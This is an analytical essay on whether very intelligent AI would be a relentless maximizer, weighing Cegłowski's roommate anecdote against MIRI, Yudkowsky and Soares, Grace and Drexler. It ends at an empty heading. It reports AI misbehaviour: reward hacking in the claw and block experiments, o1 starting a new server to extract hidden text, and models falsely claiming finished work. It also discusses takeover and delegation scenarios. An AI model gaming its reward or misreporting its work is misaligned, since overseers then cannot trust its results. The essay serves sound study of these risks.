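# Cegłowski's "argument from my roommate": are very smart agents relentless maximizers?

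## What Cegłowski argued, and how far the roommate generalizes

The "argument from my roommate" is that great intelligence need not come with much drive. It is an objection to a well-known fear about advanced AI, that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue its goals relentlessly, make itself even more intelligent, and push humanity aside in the process. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who owns the bookmarking site Pinboard, made the argument in a talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia, on 29 October 2016. The text version, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), is on his website, Idle Words.

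*Superintelligence*, the bestselling book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, prompted Cegłowski's 45-minute talk, according to Boing Boing (2016). Brundage (2015), who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing on long-term AI risk, most of which had appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski within three months in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Boing Boing summarized the talk again almost ten years later in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

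### The premise under attack

Bostrom's case and most of the replies to Cegłowski rely on a few concepts. One is the *maximizer*, an agent that always picks the action it expects to score highest on some measure, however high its score already is. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that runs a paperclip factory and ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

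The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have a stupid goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources, survival and self-improvement. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure malaria could both use more computers, and switching either one off would stop its work. *Recursive self-improvement* is an AI repeatedly redesigning itself, with each version better at designing the next.

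Cegłowski lays out Bostrom's case as six premises. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible. The brain is an ordinary but very complicated arrangement of matter. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Computers can still get much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics. Finally, whatever goals an AI had, it would want to improve itself.

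To show how these fit together, he imagines a team building a robot that tells jokes. The robot gets good enough to help redesign itself. One weekend, while the researchers are at home, it keeps improving its ability to improve things, and on Monday its jokes are so funny that everyone who hears one dies laughing. The robot's only goal is to be funny, and it has no malice. Once humanity is gone, it builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse, out to the far end of the galaxy.

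Cegłowski uses the roommate to answer the sixth premise, which applies instrumental convergence to self-improvement. The other five premises are about what is physically possible and how fast it could happen. Without the sixth, they suggest that a machine could become vastly more intelligent, but give no reason to think it would try to.

### The wording

The argument takes up three short paragraphs. Cegłowski says his roommate was the smartest person he ever met, but did nothing except "lie around and play World of Warcraft between bong rips". (*World of Warcraft* is an online role-playing game.) He concludes that it takes "unwarranted assumptions about the nature of motivation" to suppose that any intelligent agent will want to improve itself recursively, "let alone conquer the galaxy", to achieve its goals. He closes by joking that it is "perfectly possible" that an AI won't do much of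 anything, except use its "powers of hyperpersuasion" to get people to bring it brownies.

The AI in the joke can talk people into things better than any human could. It has a goal and takes effective steps toward it, but it wants nothing bigger than a brownie.

The "argument from my roommate" may have a different name in the recorded talk. Shapira (2024), in *Maciej Ceglowski, Pinboard Founder, Says the Idea of Superintelligence "Eats Smart People"*, played the recording on a podcast and commented on it. The episode's chapter list has "The Argument from Life Experience" directly before "The Argument from Brain Surgery", where the written version has the roommate argument, so the two are presumably the same. At least one other title also seems to differ, with Robinson Crusoe in place of Gilligan's Island.

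Shortly before the argument from his roommate, Cegłowski makes an "argument from complex motivations", in which he rejects the orthogonality thesis because complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. The two arguments are in tension. If a brilliant man can want little more from life than to play a game and smoke a bong, then high intelligence can go with a very simple aim, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

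### Two arguments in one anecdote

Cegłowski's words leave room for a modest argument and a strong one. The modest argument runs:

1. The roommate was extremely intelligent.
2. He had no wish to improve himself without end, or to gain power.
3. So it is false that *any* intelligent agent will want those things.

This is valid. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, so the argument requires only that the anecdote is true and that "intelligent" means roughly the same thing for machines as for roommates. The second line is weaker than it seems. The roommate could not redesign his own mind, so the fact that he didn't tells us little about whether he would like to. Cegłowski points out this same limit in his next argument, where he says he cannot make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on the relevant part of his brain.

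Even if the modest argument succeeds, a defender of the sixth premise could still argue that most very intelligent agents would seek self-improvement, or that the ones engineers are likely to build would. A single idle genius refutes neither claim, but he does show that being very intelligent doesn't guarantee being very driven. Anyone who predicts that a very intelligent agent will be very driven therefore needs a further reason.

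The strong argument runs:

1. The most intelligent person Cegłowski ever met was idle.
2. Very intelligent people are usually like that.
3. Very capable AI will resemble very intelligent people in this respect.
4. So very capable AI will probably be idle.

The phrase "perfectly possible" commits Cegłowski only to the modest version, but he goes further elsewhere in the talk. He thinks it "very likely" that a paperclip maximizer would spend all its time writing poems about paperclips or getting into flame wars on Reddit, and he suggests that any mind much smarter than a human one might sink into despair or Buddha-like contemplation. It is therefore fair to attribute the strong version to him, but the roommate example doesn't establish it, because it supplies only the argument's first line.

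One case gives no frequency. This case is also a biased draw: people tell stories about the brilliant layabout because they expect brilliant people to achieve things, and nobody dines out on the smart roommate who became an actuary. The third line is in trouble by Cegłowski's own lights. He grants, as part of Bostrom's third premise, that the human level of intelligence, speed of thought and set of biases are accidents of evolutionary history, and that other minds could be very different. If that is right, one man's habits are poor evidence about a machine's. (It is equally a problem for anyone who pictures a future AI as an ambitious executive.)

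### What was the roommate an example of?

A person could lie around all day for at least three different reasons, and the anecdote does not distinguish between them.

The roommate might have *low ambition*, meaning that his wants are small and easily met. He might have *effort aversion*, meaning that he dislikes work, whatever the size of his wants. Or he might be *incoherent*, meaning that his behaviour serves no consistent goal because he gets distracted, changes his aims or sabotages himself.

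Suppose someone offers the roommate a fortune just for nodding. If he has little ambition, he may well be indifferent, since he already has what he wants. If he is merely averse to effort, he accepts at once and stays idle. If he is incoherent, he might accept the money, resolve to finish his degree with it, and go back to his game within days without enrolling.

Idleness is usually not a sign of incoherence. A man who wants to play games all day, arranges his life so that he can, and is content with the result may be perfectly consistent, even if other people don't think much of his goal. He may not be averse to effort, either. Keen *World of Warcraft* players put in hundreds of hours of repetitive work, which takes stamina even if they look idle to others.

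Cegłowski's other examples scatter in the same way. The AI with its brownies has low ambition. The paperclip maximizer that drifts into poetry and flame wars is incoherent, at least if paperclips were really its goal. So, apparently, is the advertising system AdSense, which he thinks would respond to becoming sentient by loading itself into a self-driving car and driving off a cliff. The differences matter because a reply that works against an AI with small wants may do nothing against one that can't keep to a plan. (Whether smarter entities are in fact less coherent is a separate empirical question.)

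### The roommate among other people

The strong argument's second line, that very intelligent people are usually idle, can be checked, because psychologists have measured intelligence and personality together for about a century. Stanek and Ones published the largest synthesis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and as the book *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023). They ran 3,543 meta-analyses relating 79 personality traits to 97 cognitive abilities. Their *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* draws on research from 1925 to 2013.

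The obvious trait to start with is conscientiousness, the broad tendency to be organized, dependable and hard-working. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, put its correlation with general mental ability at .01, across 345,165 people. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so this is about as close to nothing as such research gets. Narrower traits come nearer to what the roommate lacked, or may have lacked:

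| Trait | Reading it bears on | Correlation with general mental ability | 80% range | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Low ambition | .06 | −.16 to .29 | 46,473 |
| Achievement | Low ambition | .04 | −.10 to .18 | 69,656 |
| Industriousness | Effort aversion | .32 | .23 to .42 | 383,960 |
| Industriousness, without the largest sample | Effort aversion | .13 | −.11 to .36 | 29,414 |
| Persistence | Effort aversion, incoherence | .04 | −.08 to .17 | 27,551 |
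| Self-control | Incoherence | .01 | −.09 to .12 | 36,714 |

The correlations are corrected for measurement error, and the 80% range is an estimate of how much the true correlation varies across settings. The traits match the readings only loosely. No questionnaire here measures incoherence itself, and self-control is just the closest trait to it.

Industriousness is the only trait in the table with a sizeable correlation, at .32. *Of Anchors & Sails* adopts a rule of thumb in which .10 is small, .20 medium and .30 large, and Stanek and Ones single out industriousness as a noteworthy positive correlate of ability. But more than nine in ten of the people behind the .32 come from one study, Project Talent, a huge survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. When Stanek and Ones (2023) left that study out, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation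 fell to .13, with a range that includes zero. The smaller figure seems safer to reason from. It still counts against the strong argument, since smarter people come out as slightly harder-working.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Mind-Personality Relations from Childhood to Early Adulthood* describes a negative relation between conscientiousness and intelligence, and suggests that organized effort may compensate for lower ability. If so, very bright people can get by with less effort, and the roommate may be less of an exception. Stanek and Ones do find a correlation of −.14 between conscientiousness and fluid ability, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. But industriousness (.03) and achievement (−.02) are almost unrelated to fluid ability. The facet with the large negative correlation is order, at −.32, although the closely related trait of orderliness has a slightly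 positive one. Taken at face value, these results suggest that people with higher fluid ability are less tidy rather than less hardworking. Another meta-analysis, *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023), tested six facets of conscientiousness and found statistically significant relations with ability for only two, order and achievement striving.

Research on gifted people gives little sign that population averages hide something peculiar about the very smartest, the group the roommate supposedly belonged to. According to *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?*, of the five broad personality factors, only openness and neuroticism have shown reproducible links with giftedness. Macke, de León and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Relationship between Personality, Cognitive Ability, and Work Engagement*, compared 353 members of Mensa Sweden, a society for people with very high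 IQs, with an online sample that scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on an ability test. The Mensa members were higher in openness and honesty-humility, and most personality traits were related to work engagement in much the same way in both groups. Mensa is an imperfect sample for finding people like the roommate, though, because joining takes some initiative.

Someone who knows many brilliant people should expect to meet one like Cegłowski's roommate sooner or later, but should also expect most of the others to be different. Suppose that ability and industriousness both follow bell curves, and that the correlation of .13 holds even at the highest levels of ability. Then among people three standard deviations above average in ability, roughly one person in 740, about 35 percent would be less industrious than average, and nearly 5 percent would be in the laziest tenth of the population.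 With the higher correlation of .32, those shares would be 16 percent and a little under 1 percent.

This supports the modest argument better than the anecdote does, because it shows in large samples that intelligence and drive are easily separated in humans. The strong argument can no longer rely on its second line.

These numbers are much harder to generalize to other kinds of minds. Everyone in the samples is human, and the gap between the least and most able of them may be tiny compared with the gap between any of them and a superintelligence. Two traits can be weakly related within a narrow range but strongly related over a wide one. For example, height may be a poor predictor of who scores most in a professional basketball league but a good predictor of who gets into the league. Stanek and Ones also did not correct for restricted range, so the correlations from studies of people with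 similar ability, such as students at a single university, are probably too low.

Correlations among people have a further limit that more data would not remove. They describe how people differ and leave out what people have in common. Nearly everyone, presumably including the roommate, gets hungry, bored and lonely, and will go to some trouble about it. Evolution gave people this minimum level of drive and also set a maximum, through fatigue and the need for sleep, but a machine might have neither.

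## Would AI systems be driven by default?

MIRI did not dispute the story about the roommate. Its reply of 13 January 2017 grants that humans aren't maximizers, and takes this as a sign that engineers may be able to build advanced AI that sticks to limited tasks, which would avert the disasters Bostrom describes. MIRI's objection is that nobody should expect to get such an AI without trying. (The newsletter that MIRI (2017) sent out the next month credits the reply to Matthew Graves, a new staff writer, though the byline on MIRI's page reads Matthew Gray.)

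MIRI also thinks Cegłowski misstated the claim he was attacking. On its reading, Bostrom said only that self-improvement, if feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals, not that all intelligent agents will want to improve themselves. If so, the modest version of the roommate argument refutes something Bostrom didn't claim. The remaining dispute is about how AI will turn out if nobody makes a special effort to limit it.

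MIRI argues that AI will turn out driven, partly for commercial reasons. Companies profit from systems that solve more kinds of practical problems, faster and more reliably, and nobody has a similar reason to build a perfect *World of Warcraft* player that does nothing else. A more limited AI might be safer, but a company that builds one may give up some profit or fall behind a competitor. MIRI also argues that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness." Game theory, economics and AI all start from a mathematical description of an agent that maximizes a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. MIRI concludes that people have to design limited ambition into an AI. It recommends research on how to define a limited task, and on "low impact" systems, which would do their job while changing little else.

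So MIRI would be glad to have an AI like the roommate, or at least one with his modest aims. Elsewhere in the reply, it advises developers to start with modest goals, because these may be easier to get right and may do less damage if they go wrong.

### What profit rewards

MIRI lists five propositions and says it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any one of them. One is that there are strong economic incentives to create autonomous agents that approximately maximize the objectives people assign to them.

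The strength of this argument depends on what was wrong with the roommate. If he was averse to effort or incoherent, an AI like him would be a bad product, and companies will try hard not to build one. But if he only lacked ambition, an AI like him could sell well. A bookkeeping AI that works through the accounts all night and has no goal beyond finishing them is about the best bookkeeper a firm could buy. Profit is a good reason to expect hard-working AI, but a much weaker reason to expect AI with large aims of its own. MIRI's example of an AI that only plays *World of Warcraft* blurs this distinction, because that AI's goal is useless, however large or small it is.

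Some jobs have no natural stopping point. An owner who tells an AI to raise a company's profits will not usually name a figure at which it should stop, and one who does may lose to competitors who do not. For such work, the market could favour AI systems that are closer to maximizers.

When customers recently complained that their coding tools were putting in too little effort, the companies set about restoring it, as MIRI's argument would predict. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Fortune (2026), she concluded that it had become "lazy" because it stopped reasoning too early and took the easiest or fastest action instead of the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. OpenAI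 has faced similar complaints and said it was working on fixes. But these customers wanted more thorough work on their own tasks, and a tool can provide that without having any larger aims.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, develops the distinction between useful and relentless systems in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that "goal-directed" can mean several things, and that the kind of goal-directedness companies will pay for may not be the kind that makes an AI want to control everything. She imagines a spectrum with an ordinary thermostat at one end. Further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows intelligently. Much further along is a system that seizes any opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, whether by upgrading the house, buying research or building a mining empire.

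Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without being a true utility maximizer. Every real system is one, including humans, because always finding the best action takes an impossible amount of computation. A "weak" pseudo-agent makes some outcome much more likely without looking for novel ways to achieve it or modifying itself to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a house-tidying robot that follows a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It could be very good at tidying, but none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

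Grace then argues that customers have an economic reason to stop well short of a maximizer. If the pessimists are right that a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal is a disaster, then a system some way short of a maximizer should cause smaller disasters, and its owner will notice those. As minor evidence, she says that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow rules than staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She thinks customers would still go further than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

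This seems right about routine work, but rules like the robot's fail on new problems, where a very capable AI would be most useful. Grace's picture of a future where people mainly want systems that turn one kind of input into another, as the image generator DALL-E does, also looks much less plausible now that companies sell agents like Claude Code. But her main distinction still holds, because an agent can finish a long programming job without being anything like the thermostat with a mining empire.

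### Is laziness harder to specify?

MIRI's technical claim is easier to assess when written out. Let E[U(a)] be the expected utility of an action a, meaning the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A maximizer follows the rule:

*choose the action a with the highest E[U(a)].*

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any plan that meets a set threshold and does not look for a better one. With a threshold t, its rule is:

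*choose any action a for which E[U(a)] is at least t.*

The second rule is hardly longer than the first, so simple laziness is not hard to specify. Safe laziness is hard to specify because a low-impact AI needs a measure of how much it has changed the world, and someone has to decide which changes count. Even a robot that fetches a cup of coffee uses up coffee, gets in people's way and leaves somebody more awake. This difficulty is a good reason to do the research MIRI recommends, but a weak reason to think that AI will be a maximizer if nobody does it.

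An AI need not have the goal its designer writes down, although the claim also assumes that it will. Developers of current models use a written objective to score the model during training, while an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, an essay that Eric Drexler revised in January 2026, gives the example of a system trained to win a game. That training does not require the system to want to play often, or at all. A chess program that plays brilliantly when someone gives it a position, and otherwise does nothing, gets a perfect score.

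MIRI's own leaders now describe AI in much the same way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, stress that developers grow AIs rather than craft them. They also say that nobody knows how to reliably give a modern AI any particular goal or disposition. If that is true, it hardly matters which goals are easiest to write down, and the 2017 argument needs to be replaced.

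### The 2025 version

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why developers shouldn't make AIs that can't be bothered to take over the world. Their main answer is that it doesn't look easy to make an AI that is both extremely smart and that lazy. They add that companies wouldn't do it anyway, because lazy AI is less profitable. But then they suppose that profit is no obstacle, and imagine a huge international project that spends heavily on training exercises that penalize an AI for doing more than a problem requires, or for persisting when a problem would take too much effort.

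They predict that even this would produce only "something like a surface patch". The AI would talk and act like a lazy person, but laziness would not be built into all of its planning. It would wear off as developers pushed the AI until it could cure cancer, or as the AI reflected on itself and changed itself. Their main reason is that they think "Push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push it a little, but not too hard, and don't build anything else that pushes harder." They also argue that laziness may not be safe, because a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to do its work.

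They do give an argument for the commercial claim: exercises that punish persistence would spoil tenacious products such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. As described above, this argument is limited because it concerns effort rather than ambition. They openly present the surface patch as a prediction. They call the claim about simplicity a recurring lesson of research on the problem but cite none of that research there, and they describe their analogies as simplified stand-ins for a reason that is harder to convey. They offer little to persuade a reader who doesn't already share their view of planning.

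That is a serious gap, because the other claims don't show on their own that AI systems would be driven by default. If nobody can reliably train an AI to be lazy, nobody can reliably train it to be relentless either, so expecting drive requires another reason. Hard pursuit also isn't obviously the simpler structure, since "Push until the job is done, then stop" is a short rule too. Most of the complication in their lazy rule comes from the conditions that would make it safe, as it did with low impact.

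Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument in another part of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*. They argue that developers will keep pushing AI toward harder problems, and that persistence helps solve hard problems. They accept that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease through a simple drug discovery, without much initiative. But they think curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic AI that can run its own experiments and keep going when they fail.

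They also discuss people like the roommate, conceding that some humans "laze around or give up at the first sign of adversity" but arguing that humanity's great feats of science and engineering depend on tenacious people and institutions. This is a good reply to the strong version of Cegłowski's argument. The roommate impressed Cegłowski with his ability, whereas AI companies train their systems for results, so a system that could do the work but doesn't will score badly.

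Yudkowsky and Soares cite an incident with o1 as an early sign of such drive. OpenAI was testing whether the model could break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the text. They stress that o1 was trained to solve puzzles in general, not to hack, so they think the persistence came along with the problem-solving skill.

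How much this proves depends on what "drive" means. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* says that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and staying focused. In that sense, a coding agent that keeps working until its program runs wants the program to run. Any AI that can finish long, difficult tasks will then want things almost by definition, but this doesn't imply that it will want anything once the task is over.

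They get from one to the other by an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants by giving them separate desires for hot meals, sharper axes and attractive mates. Those desires outlived their original function, and people went on to invent birth control even though evolution had shaped them to reproduce. In the same way, training might leave an AI with lasting drives that its developers never intended.

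Drexler thinks evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training, and prefers a comparison with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. Evolution selected whole organisms, which had to survive to pass anything on, so self-preservation underlies everything else about them. Training selects for performance on tasks, and the system's own survival is not part of the score. Drexler accepts instrumental convergence, but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, and a system can reason about goals without having any to act on.

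He concedes that language models learn from the writing of people who value their own survival and seek power, and that they can reproduce those patterns. He also concedes that some kinds of training and some ways of using AI could produce real autonomous goals. He argues that he needs to show only that *some* highly capable systems can stay limited, whereas his opponents need a claim about all of them. That may be enough to show that safe designs exist, but whether AI systems would be driven by default depends on which designs companies choose, and a single example of a well-behaved architecture, like the single example of an idle roommate, doesn't settle that.

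### Coherence arguments

Another argument that advanced AI will be driven doesn't depend on the market or the details of training. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that any agent will waste things it values unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such waste, so it should look like a maximizer.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a customer prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a slice with mushrooms, and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onions, and then the onions for mushrooms, both at no charge, and he accepts each time. He now has the mushroom slice he was going to get anyway, and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because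 the seller could repeat it until the customer runs out of pennies.

No set of scores fits these preferences, since onions would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushrooms, and mushrooms higher than onions. Someone whose preferences fit a set of scores can't lose money this way. More elaborate versions of the argument cover choices under uncertainty and trade-offs between goods. Together, they are supposed to show that an agent avoids this kind of loss only if it acts as though it had a utility function and consistent probabilities. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem shows this.

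Even if the theorems hold, they don't determine what an agent should value, as Yudkowsky himself emphasizes. Building on this point, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour perfectly maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives the complete history of what the agent does a score of 1 and every other history a score of 0. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that no observed behaviour can therefore show an agent to be incoherent, and that coherence does not logically require an agent to pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

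The roommate doesn't need such an artificial function to be coherent. Suppose he prefers an evening of *World of Warcraft* to an evening of study, and an evening of study to a night shift. His preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can pump money out of him, and he counts as maximizing something like comfort. His aversion to effort fits too, since effort can count as a disutility. Coherence arguments give him a reason to change only if his preferences are incoherent, not if he is merely lazy or content.

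*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. According to a summary by AI Impacts (2021), her point is that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit.

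The pizza customer shows how that could happen. Some strange utility function would rank going in circles highest, so the theorems permit it. But if he cares about pizza and money, he has a reason to stop. An AI that already had goals but pursued them erratically might likewise have a reason to become more consistent.

Grace later pointed out that such repairs can fail. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value oranges and pears equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are as circular as before. She suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, but says she doesn't know. More broadly, she objects that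 nobody has measured how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that nobody knows how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster.

### Does training make AI lazy?

The boldest sceptics think training pushes AI systems away from being driven. Training rewards whatever gets a good score, and cheating is often the easiest way to get one. In one experiment, people watched a simulated claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. In another, researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's underside. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm turned it upside down, which also raised its underside.

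Computation is also expensive, so if two models seem equally good, a company will prefer the one that answers faster and uses less computation. Companies have reason to train out overreach too, because it annoys customers and can lead to lawsuits. On this view, these pressures would probably produce an AI that does as little work as it can get away with, and such an AI would have no reason to attempt something as difficult and risky as conquering the world.

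Current models provide some support for Cegłowski's argument. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work, stop early and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Complaints about Claude Code are similar.

But a system can cut corners and still be driven. The arm that flipped the block got its reward by the easiest available route, and a perfect maximizer of that reward would have done the same. In the o1 incident, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as a sign of tenacity, the model also took a shortcut, getting the hidden text without breaking into the server it was supposed to attack. Even stopping early is ambiguous evidence, because a system driven only by its grade gains nothing by finishing if the grader can't tell a finished job from an unfinished one.

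One way to tell the difference is to grade more strictly, so that only complete work scores well. A system that pursues a high score will then work harder, while one that is averse to effort may still quit. Developers also train on the stricter grades, which would tend to make quitting less common. The argument for lazy AI is therefore strongest where people can't easily judge the work, as with a long strategy report. It is much weaker in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the result and a half-finished answer fails.

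## Would an unambitious AI be harmless?

Yudkowsky and Soares think people should worry even if Cegłowski is right and the first very intelligent AI is lazy. They give two reasons in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. First, an AI may seem to have low ambition only because large changes are still hard for it to make. Second, an AI that is averse to effort has a reason to build a hard-working one.

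### The genie in the lamp

When people tell Yudkowsky and Soares that they have no vast ambitions, the two ask them to imagine a lamp with a friendly genie in it. The genie gives its owner what he actually wants and warns him about side effects, starting with those he would mind most. Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether someone could talk the owner into considering wiping out malaria. Anyone who says yes wants at least one large thing, and only the effort and the risk have held them back. Intelligence works a little like the genie, because a more capable agent can change more of the world with the same effort.

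Yudkowsky had already applied this to people like the roommate in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He points out that nobody has ever credibly offered your easygoing friend the universe, so you can't infer that your friend wouldn't want it. He accepts that some people would do nothing with it, but thinks there are fewer of them than it seems.

This is a good objection to inferring low ambition from idleness. But the malaria example relies on most people caring at least a little about strangers. Someone who cared only about his own comfort would ask the genie only for more comfort. The argument shows that many humans have large wants they never act on, but it doesn't show whether an AI would have any.

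Yudkowsky and Soares think an unambitious AI would probably be harmless, but they expect an AI to have many strange preferences, at least one of which has no limit. In *Can the AI be satisfied…?*, they point out that a want for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but that a set of wants is insatiable if even one of them is. Even an AI that wants only to paint one car red could keep spending energy on making sure that the car is red, and on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

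But an AI can always want more without wanting it enough to take risks. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. In its main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a utility of

*u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).*

This never stops rising, so the AI is insatiable in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. But its utility never reaches 1, and at $394 it is already about 0.98. The AI would therefore rather have a 51 percent chance of $394 than a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. It is still a maximizer of expected utility, yet a small wage would keep it from rebelling as long as it thought it was more likely to be paid than to win.

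That condition fails for an AI that is nearly certain of winning. If it thinks a rebellion would succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and that people would pay it as promised 99 percent of the time, no wage is high enough. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers give an AI the easily provided things it turns out to want, such as a high score from a grader, so that it has no need to cheat for them. It compares such wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but could drive almost anyone to steal. However, an AI that already has what it wants may get lazier. The proposal also has a similar limit, since Redwood still sees a high risk that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would take control. Small wants offer real protection while a takeover would be risky, but much less once an AI is nearly certain to succeed.

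### The lazy mind's servant

The delegation argument starts with a person who hates doing any more work than necessary. He seems safe to be around unless he gets the chance to create a servant who will do all his work from then on. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lazy superintelligence would have that chance. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that it might even remove its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

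An example with invented numbers shows which kinds of agent this argument applies to. An AI has a job that needs at least a 99 percent chance of success, and two ways to do it:

| Plan | Chance of success | Effort for the AI | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job itself | 99.2% | 10 | 1 |
| Build a tireless helper | 99.9% | 2 | 20 |

The helper succeeds more often because it never stops checking its work, and has more side effects for the same reason.

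A maximizer that cares only about success builds the helper, because that raises its chance of success from 99.2 to 99.9 percent. A lazy agent, or effort-minimizer, which picks the least tiring plan that reaches 99 percent, also builds the helper, because that cuts the effort from 10 to 2. A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold, and both do, so it might choose either.

Now suppose side effects also count. For the effort-minimizer, a unit of side effects is as bad as a unit of effort, so doing the job itself totals 11 and building the helper totals 22. For the other two agents, each unit of side effects takes 0.1 percentage points off a plan's score. Doing the job then scores 99.1 and building the helper scores 97.9, which is below the satisficer's threshold. All three agents therefore do the job themselves.

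This result depends on an accurate measure of side effects. If the AI counts only 5 units of the helper's side effects instead of 20, the effort-minimizer counts 7 against the helper and the other two score it 99.4, so all three return to their original choices. An AI that works hard to reduce its measured side effects is also more likely to find such a flaw in the measure. For this reason, *Mild optimization*, an explanatory article on AI that doesn't try too hard, recommends combining a penalty for side effects with a limit on how hard the AI optimizes anything, including the penalty.

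### Do satisficers want to become maximizers?

The technical version of the delegation argument goes back at least to Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong's satisficer values paperclips and has a target of nine expected paperclips, so it is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. He points out that a maximizer with the same values would do at least as well in expectation. If the satisficer has a plan that meets its target, it can therefore also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer that can carry out the plan. This may be the simpler option for an AI that can rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless they have extremely well-made rules against turning themselves into maximizers.

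Armstrong's title is stronger than this argument. A satisficer gains nothing by exceeding its target, so it has no general wish to become a maximizer, though it has no objection either. To conclude that it is likely to become one, Armstrong assumes that the AI prefers simple plans. That preference is a form of effort aversion, which is not part of being a satisficer.

A reader of Armstrong's post came up with a case where a satisficer does have to change. Sally, who needs an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so her expected winnings are only 8.5. If she makes herself a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected winnings to the 9 she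 needs.

Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she judges each choice separately. If she could pick a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she would plan to turn down the 9, but in this game a maximizer would do the same. When a satisficer's target is demanding, few strategies meet it, so the satisficer can't be much more easygoing than a maximizer.

Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximizer's goal is stable because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also approve of building a maximizer, so nothing ensures that its successors will be as easily satisfied.

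Indifference can be dangerous if an AI makes enough choices. Suppose each of a satisficer's decisions has a one-in-a-thousand chance (again an invented number) of setting up something that optimizes without limit. After a thousand decisions, there is about a 63 percent chance that this has happened at least once. But an engineer could add a rule for breaking ties, such as always preferring the plan that creates no new agents. *Mild optimization* explains that this is harder than it sounds, because an AI can add optimizing power at many points without building anything that is obviously an agent.

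### When delegation isn't worth it

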